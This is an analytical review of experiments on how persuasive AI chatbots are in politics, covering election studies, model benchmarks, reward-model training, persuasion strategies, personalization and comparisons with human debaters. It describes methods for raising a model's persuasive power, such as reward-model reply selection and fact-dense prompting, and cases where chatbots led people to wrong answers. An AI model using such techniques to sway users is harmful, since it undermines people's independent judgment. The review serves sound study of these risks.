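The 2,306 Americans in the study first rated their preference between Harris and Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), which took about six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The researchers had told the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts, and acknowledge the participant's views. Some conversations were about the candidate's policies and others about the candidate's personality.

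*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) describes a chatbot's conversation with a Trump supporter about which candidate deserved trust. The chatbot mentioned that Harris had created a Bureau of Children's Justice in California and that the Trump Organization had been fined $1.6 million for tax fraud. The supporter replied that Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy" and that "i might just vote her instead". These facts are relevant to whom to trust, so this looks like persuasion by reasons. However, reporters tend to pick striking exchanges, and most participants moved much less.

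On average, a conversation raised support for the candidate the chatbot argued for by two to three points out of 100. People who initially opposed that candidate moved the most. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts the shift of Harris supporters toward Trump at more than two points. Science News attributes the larger shift to Harris supporters, but the other reports agree with Waldron. People who talked with a chatbot that argued for their own candidate changed little. Some had little room to change, since a person who already gives Harris 95 points can add only five.

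The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot that argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, 2,118 people talked with one that argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in the smallest experiment, in which about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

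A likely explanation is that a chatbot moves people most when it can tell them something new. By late summer 2024, most Americans probably had little left to learn about Trump, whereas many Massachusetts voters had probably never thought about legalizing psychedelics. Two other results fit this explanation. Conversations about policy worked better than conversations about personality, and the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. But the experiments also differed in country, date and participants, and four contests are too few to show which difference mattered.

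### Why a shift on the scale is not a changed vote

Suppose 1,000 people intend to vote for Trump. Each rates their voting intention from 0 (certainly Trump) to 100 (certainly Harris), and anyone above 50 would vote for Harris. The table shows what happens in this invented group if a conversation moves everyone by 4 points, as among Trump voters in the United States, or by 10, as in Canada and Poland.

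| Starting answer | Number of people | After a shift of 4 | After a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 9 | 15 |
| 25 | 300 | 29 | 35 |
| 42 | 60 | 46 | 52 |
| 48 | 40 | 52 | 58 |

A shift of 4 points moves only the 40 people who started at 48 past the midpoint, or 1 in 25. A shift of 10 points moves 100 people past it, or 1 in 10. Everyone else likes Harris slightly more but still votes for Trump. The number of votes that change depends on both the size of the shift and how many people start near the middle.

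The example reproduces the proportions that Myers and Rosenbluth report. About 1 in 25 Americans, and about 1 in 10 Canadians and Poles, went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* breaks down the American figure by candidate, with 1 in 21 switching to Harris and 1 in 35 to Trump. Real participants did not all move by the same amount. Some people near the middle would also have given a different answer the second time without any persuasion, so a count of switchers needs a control group just as much as an average does.

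Commentators have described these numbers very differently. Science News concludes that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, and quotes Argyle's view that a chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate. Rand, a senior author of the study, said the effects were enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Both descriptions fit a figure of 1 in 25. In an evenly split electorate of 1,000, if all 500 people on one side had the conversation and 1 in 25 switched, the other side would gain 20 votes and lead by 40. If only 10 of the 500 had the conversation, the expected change would be less than half a vote.

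Even the people who switched had changed only what they told a researcher a few minutes after the chat. About a third of the effect remained a month later (see the section on duration).

### The advertising yardstick

Rand told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than one would expect from campaign ads. The usual reference for ads is a set of 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), who found small effects regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver. Vargiu and Nai, drawing on Kalla and Broockman's work, estimate that advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

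Waldron calls the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters roughly four times the effect of traditional ads, which implies that an ad moves people by about one point. This comparison favors the chatbot because it uses the group that moved most. The average shift for all participants was two to three points, so a fairer estimate is two to three times the effect of an ad. The chatbot also had about six minutes of a person's attention, while a typical television ad lasts 30 seconds. A campaign might use those six minutes to show several ads, but no one in the election experiment saw any ads.

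### Newer models against a campaign video

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object to comparing chatbots with ads from older studies, because the participants and settings differ, so they tested chatbots and ads in the same experiment. They used frontier models, the most capable available at the time, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released in 2025.

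In August 2025 the researchers assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues. On immigration, the chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case for immigration, and a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics. On the minimum wage, the chatbot argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

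Participants answered on a five-point agreement scale, but the researchers grouped the answers into support or no support for the policy. They therefore counted supporters, whereas Lin and colleagues measured points on a slider. This grouping hides a move from strong to mild disagreement but records a move from neutral to mild agreement as a change from no support to support.

On immigration, the chatbots won over about 20 more people in every 100 than the placebo did, and the video won over 13.5 more. On the minimum wage, the chatbots won over 13.6 more, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their own earlier study for comparison. That study had found an effect of 9.7 people in 100, which fell to 5.9 when they reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots' advantage on this issue is therefore large if one trusts the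 adjustment and moderate if one doesn't. The immigration result is more reliable, and there the chatbots were about one and a half times as effective as the video.

A video of a minute or less changed the answers of 13.5% of people, although ads hardly change votes. Views on college tuition for immigrants seem much easier to change than views on presidential candidates, so much of the chatbots' success probably comes from the choice of question rather than any special power of conversation. Argyle predicted this pattern for policies that get little attention.

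The comparison also involves different amounts of material. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, about four minutes of speech at an ordinary pace, while the participant typed 68 words over seven turns. The typical participant mostly read an argument and did little to develop one, though people can think hard without typing much.

### Differences between models and prompts

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer versions of most of the models. This time each chatbot argued against the opinion the participant had given beforehand. The models tried to persuade in every conversation except one, in which Anthropic's Claude declined and discussed both sides.

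In both experiments the researchers also varied the prompt, telling the model either simply to persuade (the plain prompt) or to persuade with facts and evidence (the information prompt). Hackenburg and colleagues had found the information prompt the most effective of the eight they tried. The table shows how many more people in every 100 were won over than in the placebo group, averaged over both issues.

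| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

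Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models persuade best and Grok worst. Averaged over the two prompts, Claude came first in both experiments, but Grok came last only in November; in August, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The information prompt did not increase persuasion overall, and it made OpenAI's models less persuasive in both experiments. The drop for GPT-4.1 is too large to attribute easily to chance. GPT-5's drop was steeper but is less certain, because the November estimates are much less precise.

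To find out why, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged a concrete action, such as signing a petition, which GPT-5 often did under the plain prompt. They changed less in conversations where the chatbot rebutted the participant. Neither result shows that the strategy caused the change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already agrees, and argue harder because the person is resisting.

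The chatbots were also more successful when they argued for the two policies than against them. Depending on the model, they won over 17% to 26% of opponents but only 8% to 12% of supporters. This could mean that the models argue better for the liberal side, but it could equally mean that conservatives who take paid surveys are easier to persuade, or that these two policies have better arguments in their favor. The study's design cannot separate these explanations because the opponents and supporters were different people.

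### Whether participants were only being obliging

Demand effects could still explain these shifts. Mummolo and Peterson found little sign of such effects, but their respondents had not just spent several minutes talking with an obvious advocate. The chatbot experiments provide their own evidence against this explanation, because some groups had equal reason to give the answers they thought were wanted, yet their views moved by different amounts.

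In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 16.7 people in 100 on the minimum wage and Grok 4 won over 10.7. Participants in both groups had the same task, faced a chatbot with the same goal and answered the same question afterwards. If participants had only wanted to please the researchers, the two models should have done equally well. The gap of six people in 100 is about three times its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance can throw off an estimate, so what the models wrote very probably made a difference.

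Lin and colleagues provide a similar comparison. When they told the chatbot not to use facts and evidence, its persuasiveness fell by about half in one trial, according to Myers and Rosenbluth. Chen and colleagues object that this test doesn't isolate the effect of facts, since forbidding a model to use them may make it a worse conversationalist in general. The result counts against the skeptic under either explanation, because participants could still tell which candidate the chatbot was promoting, yet they moved less.

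The immigration video's purpose was as obvious as the chatbot's, and it also shifted fewer people's views. This comparison is weaker, because people may feel some obligation toward a partner who has answered them politely for several minutes but none toward a video.

These comparisons measure differences between groups, so they show that people were not just being polite, but a fixed amount of politeness could still be part of every result, including the 10.7 for Grok 4. The placebo groups do not remove it, because their members watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page and never talked with a chatbot. A neutral conversation would be a better control, but it would give participants no opinion to be polite about. Researchers could reduce the effect of politeness by asking the policy question again in what looked like an unrelated survey from a different organization, where participants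 would have no reason to connect their answer with the chatbot.

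## What makes a chatbot more or less persuasive

Given the same task, some language models persuade more people than others. To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. They randomly assigned all of these within the same experiments so they could compare the effects of each.

### The 707-issue experiments

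The researchers ran three studies in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one study. The 19 models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most capable at the time. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

For the first round of conversations, the researchers took ten political opinions from YouGov polls. They chose opinions with moderate public support so that participants' views had room to change. For the later rounds they assembled 697 more, many of them written by GPT-4o, and removed any that were unclear or irrelevant. The full set of 707 was balanced between left and right. The wide range matters because results from one or two questions may not hold for others, as the gap between immigration and the minimum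 wage in the previous section showed.

The participants were paid volunteers and did not represent the British public. Reweighting them by age, sex and education to match the census barely changed the main results. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which effects among such volunteers correlated strongly with effects in representative samples. They conclude that the ranking of the influences should hold more widely even if the exact effect sizes do not.

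### Conversation against a written message

In two of the studies, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved attitudes by 6.1pp, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94pp more than that. GPT-4.5's message moved attitudes by 6.9pp, and a conversation moved them 3.60pp more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.

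Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, but their study was smaller, and a three-point gap is easy to miss without a large sample. The new result doesn't explain why conversation works better. Most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute, so those who had a conversation spent far longer on the subject and probably saw more arguments. To isolate the effect of being able to reply, researchers would need to compare the conversation with a written message that is as long and contains as many facts. The advantage had also almost disappeared a month later, as the section on duration describes.

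### Larger models

Developers make models more capable partly by using more compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations performed during the initial training on text. If persuasiveness rose steeply with compute, the companies with the most computers would also have the most persuasive models. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59 percentage point increase in the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

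Because models differ in more than size, the researchers gave a set of openly available models the same post-training for ordinary conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an increase in persuasion of 1.83 percentage points. The table shows four of them, all from the first study, followed by four commercial models from the third study. The developers of the commercial models had post-trained them in their own ways.

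| Model | Compute, as a multiple of the smallest model's | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 23 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 875 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 405B | about 5,100 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | about 5,300 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | about 5,300 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 29,000 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | about 64,000 | 9.1 |

Among the open models, the gains in persuasiveness seem to shrink as the models grow. The 7B Qwen model used 23 times the compute of the smallest Qwen and was about four points more persuasive, while the 405B Llama used nearly six times the compute of the 70B version and was less than one point more persuasive. A curve fitted the results for these models slightly better than a straight line, but the improvement was too small for the researchers to drop the line.

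Among the commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute was 0.32 percentage points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Outsiders also had to estimate the compute, because the companies do not publish it.

The straight-line fit predicts that a model trained with 100 times the compute of the leading models of 2025 would have a persuasive effect 3.19pp larger than their 10.6pp. If the gains are already shrinking, the increase would be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing earlier work that found diminishing returns from larger models.

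### Training a model to persuade

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training. They infer this by elimination, because OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what it changed. The company may have been training the model for something else, such as fuller or more confident answers, and made it more persuasive by accident.

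The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive by further training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, so that the models would imitate them. This raised the persuasive effect by only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The second method used a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. On the open models, this added 2.32pp to an average effect of 7.3pp.

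The smallest model treated this way, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 5.9pp to 9.0pp, a gain of about half, which matches the 51% that the paper's abstract gives as the largest improvement from post-training. This brought the model level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has about 50 times its estimated compute. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) said in the press release *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that very small models could be fine-tuned to match massive commercial ones.

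The small model relied on a reward model for scoring, and that reward model was a modified version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own computers. Someone without access to GPT-4o would need another capable model to do the scoring, as well as tens of thousands of conversations in which people had reported their opinions before and after. A government or a well-funded campaign could obtain these, but a lone extremist with a laptop would struggle to.

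Reward models improved the persuasiveness of commercial models much less, adding 0.63pp on average to a baseline of 9.8pp. The researchers suggest this is because these models' replies are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The reward model also selected only among replies written under a single strategy, so a system that chose across strategies might do better.

### Eight strategies

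In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, with no method specified. The other seven came from research on political persuasion. The table compares each of them with the basic instruction. It also gives the average number of factual claims per conversation in the third study, which used only commercial models.

| Strategy | Change, all studies (pp) | Change, third study (pp) | Claims, third study |
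|---|---|---|---|
| Information: give plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice from all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate: combine techniques from parliamentary speeches | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling: use personal experiences and narratives | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
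| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information strategy had a persuasive effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although both have worked well for human campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these methods may suit people better than machines. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and people may not believe that it cares about theirs. Deep canvassing may also devote much of a short conversation to listening.

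Other research suggests that people can warm to a chatbot without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. These changes affected how much trust and empathy participants felt, but had no consistent effect on their donations.

The advantage of facts may depend on the model and the question, since the information prompt did not make models more persuasive overall in the later experiments by Chen and colleagues. Newer models may already use plenty of facts without being told to, so the prompt may add little. But it made OpenAI's models less persuasive, which this would not explain.

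### Information density

The most persuasive strategies in the table also tended to produce the most factual claims. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot makes in one conversation, such as "Rail fares rose by 5% last year" but not "fares are unfair". Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 such claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

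They then compared the average number of claims under each strategy with the average final attitude. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but there were only eight strategies in each round of conversations, and the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The data are therefore consistent with almost anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

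A second analysis covered every combination of model, training, strategy and personalization. The researchers concluded that information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between these combinations, and 75% among commercial models. The 44% does not describe differences between participants, whose final answers varied mostly because they started with different opinions.

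To obtain the figure, the researchers compared three statistical models of participants' final attitudes. The first used only the starting attitude and the study. The second also used the number of claims expected under each combination of experimental conditions. The third also used the average attitude change expected under each combination, which set an upper limit on what the conditions could explain. As an invented example, suppose the first model explains 70.0% of the variation in final attitudes and the third explains 71.0%, so the conditions account for one percentage point. If adding the number of claims raises the first model's figure to 70.44%, information density explains 44% of that point.

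### Why more claims may not be the cause

The information strategy persuaded people more than the basic instruction did, and because the researchers assigned strategies at random, this difference can be attributed to the strategy itself. But the extra claims may not be the reason. The instruction may also have made replies longer, more confident or better organized, and any of these could have changed people's minds. Comparing models raises a similar problem, because a more capable model may both produce more facts and choose better arguments.

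The norms strategy is a good test of the effect of claims because it separates them from most other signs of a factual argument. In the third study, it led to nearly eight more claims per conversation than the basic instruction. At 0.30pp each, those claims should have added about 2.3pp, but persuasion was 0.9pp lower. Many of them were probably about what other people think, which is weak evidence that a policy is good. If so, persuasion depends on the relevance of the claims as well as their number.

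Reward models, by contrast, increased persuasion by more than the added claims can explain. On the open models, they added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which should have increased persuasion by about 0.35pp. The actual gain was 2.32pp, nearly seven times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the effects on claims and on persuasion went in the same direction, but the reward model must have been selecting mostly for something other than the number of claims, perhaps for facts that answered the participant's own concerns.

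Lin and colleagues forbade a chatbot to use facts. A stronger test would vary the number of facts while keeping length, tone and the main argument the same. If twenty facts were then more persuasive than five, the facts would be the likely cause.

Even then, it would remain unclear whether people were weighing the facts. In a nine-minute conversation with 22 claims, a new one arrives about every 25 seconds, which leaves a participant little time to check it. One person might find three of the claims relevant and change her mind for good reasons, while another might conclude from the number of claims that the chatbot knows best and defer to it. Counting claims cannot distinguish these two cases. The section on the quality of reasons covers experiments that try to.

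### Personalization

Personalization means giving the model facts about a person so that it can tailor its arguments to that person. It has worried the public since Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed to have used it in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. Hackenburg and colleagues tried it in three ways. In the first study, they gave the model the participant's starting attitude and written explanation of it. In the second study, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further items, such as age, party and political knowledge. In the second and third studies, they gave all of this to a reward model, which could use it to choose replies.

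Personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No personalization method added more than one point in any study. Each extra claim adds 0.30 points, so the average gain from personalization is about what one or two extra claims would bring.

Small gains make sense if people respond to the same arguments in much the same way. If a fact about hospital waiting times moves a young Labour voter and an elderly Conservative by similar amounts, it hardly helps to know which of them the chatbot is talking to. The comparison was also demanding, because a chatbot given no data could still learn from what participants typed, and could focus on care for the elderly if someone wrote that she was worried about her mother's care. The 0.43pp therefore measures the value of knowing more before the conversation starts, and probably understates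 the value of adapting to someone during it.

### The case that personalization is decisive

Other researchers give personalization much more weight. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalization is decisive, citing evidence that it raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader who has no personal data. The figure comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), whose comparison of GPT-4 with human persuaders is covered in the next section.

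The 81.2% figure could reflect personalization, a difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 and humans, or both. *Sensed but Not Told* describes the result as GPT-4 with demographic information outperforming human debaters, but GPT-4 might have won without the information. Measuring the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their models.

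Reporting the effect in odds also makes it sound larger than it is. If a human debater persuaded 30 people in 100, raising the odds by 81.2% would mean persuading about 44, or 14 more. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) states a similar finding more plainly, reporting that GPT-4 with demographic cues was more persuasive than a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. That summary also credits personalization for GPT-4's advantage over humans.

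*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cannot settle whether personalization makes a chatbot more persuasive, because every model in its experiment personalizes its text in the same way and only the control group reads something generic. Other research shows little sign of a consensus either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined results from earlier experiments and found only one that had explicitly used personalization.

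The best evidence on the other side comes from direct comparisons between tailored and generic messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals written by language models. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The researchers suggest that the second study's messages suited their readers better. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, perhaps because readers felt the message was meant for someone else.

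Personalization is riskier for a real campaign than for an experimenter. Participants in the 707-issue experiments described themselves shortly before the conversation, so the model's information was recent and mostly correct. A campaign often has to guess what people are like from their purchases or browsing, and wrong guesses could offset some of the persuasion gained from right ones.

Personalization therefore seems to help a little when the information is good, but the claim that it is decisive rests largely on comparisons that cannot show it. The British experiments found a small effect on attitudes, using brief explanations and a few personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test an assistant that had stored years of someone's conversations, which would have far more information about that person, including which arguments had worked on them before.

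### Suspicion of the chatbot

A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on what people have heard about it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economic policy. Each discussed that belief with ChatGPT in a three-round conversation. Telling participants beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

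The result shows that people do not respond to the arguments alone, because the warning changed what they believed about the source. But nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after the warning, so trust in the chatbot's neutrality cannot explain most of it. Both conclusions call for some caution, since suspicious participants may have written different things and received different replies.

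It is hard to judge what the drop means for considered views. A person who learns that an adviser is biased has good reason to check its claims more carefully, and Rawls's competent judge would do so. In this experiment, though, the participants were mistaken and the chatbot was trying to correct them. Politicians who accuse chatbots of bias could therefore make their supporters less likely to be manipulated or less likely to accept accurate information.

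### Every lever at once

A campaign would combine a good model, a good strategy and a reward model if it could. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that this combination would move attitudes by 15.9pp on average, compared with 9.4pp for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.1pp (26.5pp in the preprint), compared with 15.2pp for the average conversation.

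The researchers trained a statistical model on part of the data to predict how much people would move under each combination of study, AI model, training, strategy and personalization. They applied it to conversations it had not seen, chose the 500 with the highest predictions, and reported how far those participants had actually moved relative to the control group. Averaging the conversations with the largest observed shifts would have selected people who moved a lot for any reason, including a careless first answer.

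The estimate is thus based on conversations that took place, with no extrapolation to an untested system. It also fits the separate results. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the reward model had an effect of 12.7pp across all strategies. In the third study, the information strategy was about 3pp more persuasive than the average strategy. These add up to nearly 16pp, before any small gain from personalization.

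The 15.9pp figure comes from 500 conversations, about half of one percent of the total, so it is less precise than the main results. The figure for opponents rests on fewer people still. Using 15.9pp as a forecast for a campaign would be an extrapolation, because the participants were paid, met no rival chatbot arguing the other side, and answered immediately afterwards. AI could also exceed 15.9pp under experimental conditions, since the models date from May 2025 or earlier and the reward model selected from a limited set of replies.

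## Whether AI persuades better than people do

A skilled person might have matched the 15.9pp effect with the same participants. The 707-issue experiments do not settle this, because they compared chatbots with one another and with written messages. Other researchers have given machines and people the same task. In 2019 a champion debater clearly beat a machine in front of an audience, and by 2026 language models were beating champion debaters in text conversations. Several contests in between ended roughly even. The contests differed too much in their rules and measures of success to form a single trend.

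### A debating machine and an early tie

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012. In February 2019 the system debated Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world universities debating championships, on whether governments should subsidize preschool. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine very different from a modern chatbot. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for relevant claims and evidence, added general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, and arranged the material with a template. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and up to ten minutes to speak.

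The audience voted before and after the debate, and whoever gained more votes won. Project Debater argued for subsidies, which 79% supported at the start and 62% at the end. Opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. Slonim and colleagues point out that the starting positions favored him, because Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience and he could win over 87%. Project Debater lost even though more of the audience thought it had improved their knowledge of the subject (58%, against 20% for Natarajan).

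A single debate is weak evidence of average ability, so the IBM researchers also had people read opening speeches on 78 subjects without knowing who had produced them. Readers rated the quality of Project Debater's speeches close to, but below, that of human experts' speeches. The researchers did not measure whether the speeches changed readers' minds.

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants in total. AI communicators, which included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, were as persuasive as human ones overall, but less effective at changing what people intended to do. The analysis appeared in August 2023, so few of the experiments can have involved a real conversation with a modern language model, and it is best read as a baseline from before such models were common.

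### GPT-4 in ten-minute debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested the model in live conversation. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans took part in 600 short debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another participant. Software assigned sides at random, so people often had to defend positions they did not hold. In half the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

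Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares the odds of greater agreement with the opponent with those in a debate against a person who had no personal information about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
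| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal information did clearly better than the human baseline. Its odds were 81.2% higher, or 1.812 to 1, which means it was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% (1.812 ÷ 2.812) of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

The original article also compared GPT-4 with and without the personal information, and reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). Personalization may well have helped, but the study was too small to show that it did.

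The debate format also affects how the results should be interpreted. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to defend. Arguing for a position seems to have strengthened their belief in it. Participants who debated a human therefore ended up, on average, further from their opponent's view, and a persuader who left participants' views unchanged would have scored better than the humans did. Voters talking with a campaign's chatbot would not usually have spent ten minutes defending an assigned position.

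Both sides had handicaps. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than the human debaters did. The humans had only three or four minutes per stage and were paid the same whether or not they persuaded anyone.

### Paid persuaders and practiced debaters

People may argue half-heartedly if they gain nothing by winning, so in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid human persuaders for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet while taking the quiz. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

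Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Human persuaders arguing for wrong answers reduced this to 62.4%, and Claude reduced it to 55.1%, a drop about twice as large.

That advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave a lead of about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders did not become less effective. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers complied less with Claude after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed confident in the right one. This suggests that an advantage measured in a single conversation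 may not last once people have noticed the AI arguing for something wrong.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over humans. That comparison is weaker, because the researchers reused the human results from the first experiment instead of recruiting new human persuaders.

A quiz answer is also far from a considered view. Someone who does not know the answer to a trivia question has hardly any opinion to give up when they take a confident partner's word for it. The study shows that Claude could get people to rely on it more than on a paid stranger, which is useful evidence about deference but weaker evidence about political convictions.

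Experienced debaters are a harder test than ordinary people offered a bonus. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B debate 20 of them in 100 written debates. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had written which side. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 by average score. Raters scored it higher than the humans on qualities such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

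The people whose opinions were measured here were spectators, so they did not have to defend their views and the model could not respond to their doubts. Their opinions tended to move toward whichever side they thought had won, whether a human or the model had argued it. A model can therefore match good debaters before an audience and still have an advantage in private conversation, where it can answer each person's objections.

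### Why an average of no difference settles little

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies that directly compared language models with people. It found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 (95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093), measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. If answers on a 100-point scale typically varied by 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be half a point.

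This is the strongest published evidence that AI and people are equally persuasive, but it averages over very different tasks. Seven of its twelve comparisons used fixed messages rather than conversation. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, including one study in which people rated how effective vaccination messages seemed. The average also includes the debates run by Salvi and colleagues and the quiz in which Claude was more persuasive than paid humans. About 76% of the variation between the results was beyond what chance would explain, so the studies probably did not all measure the same thing.

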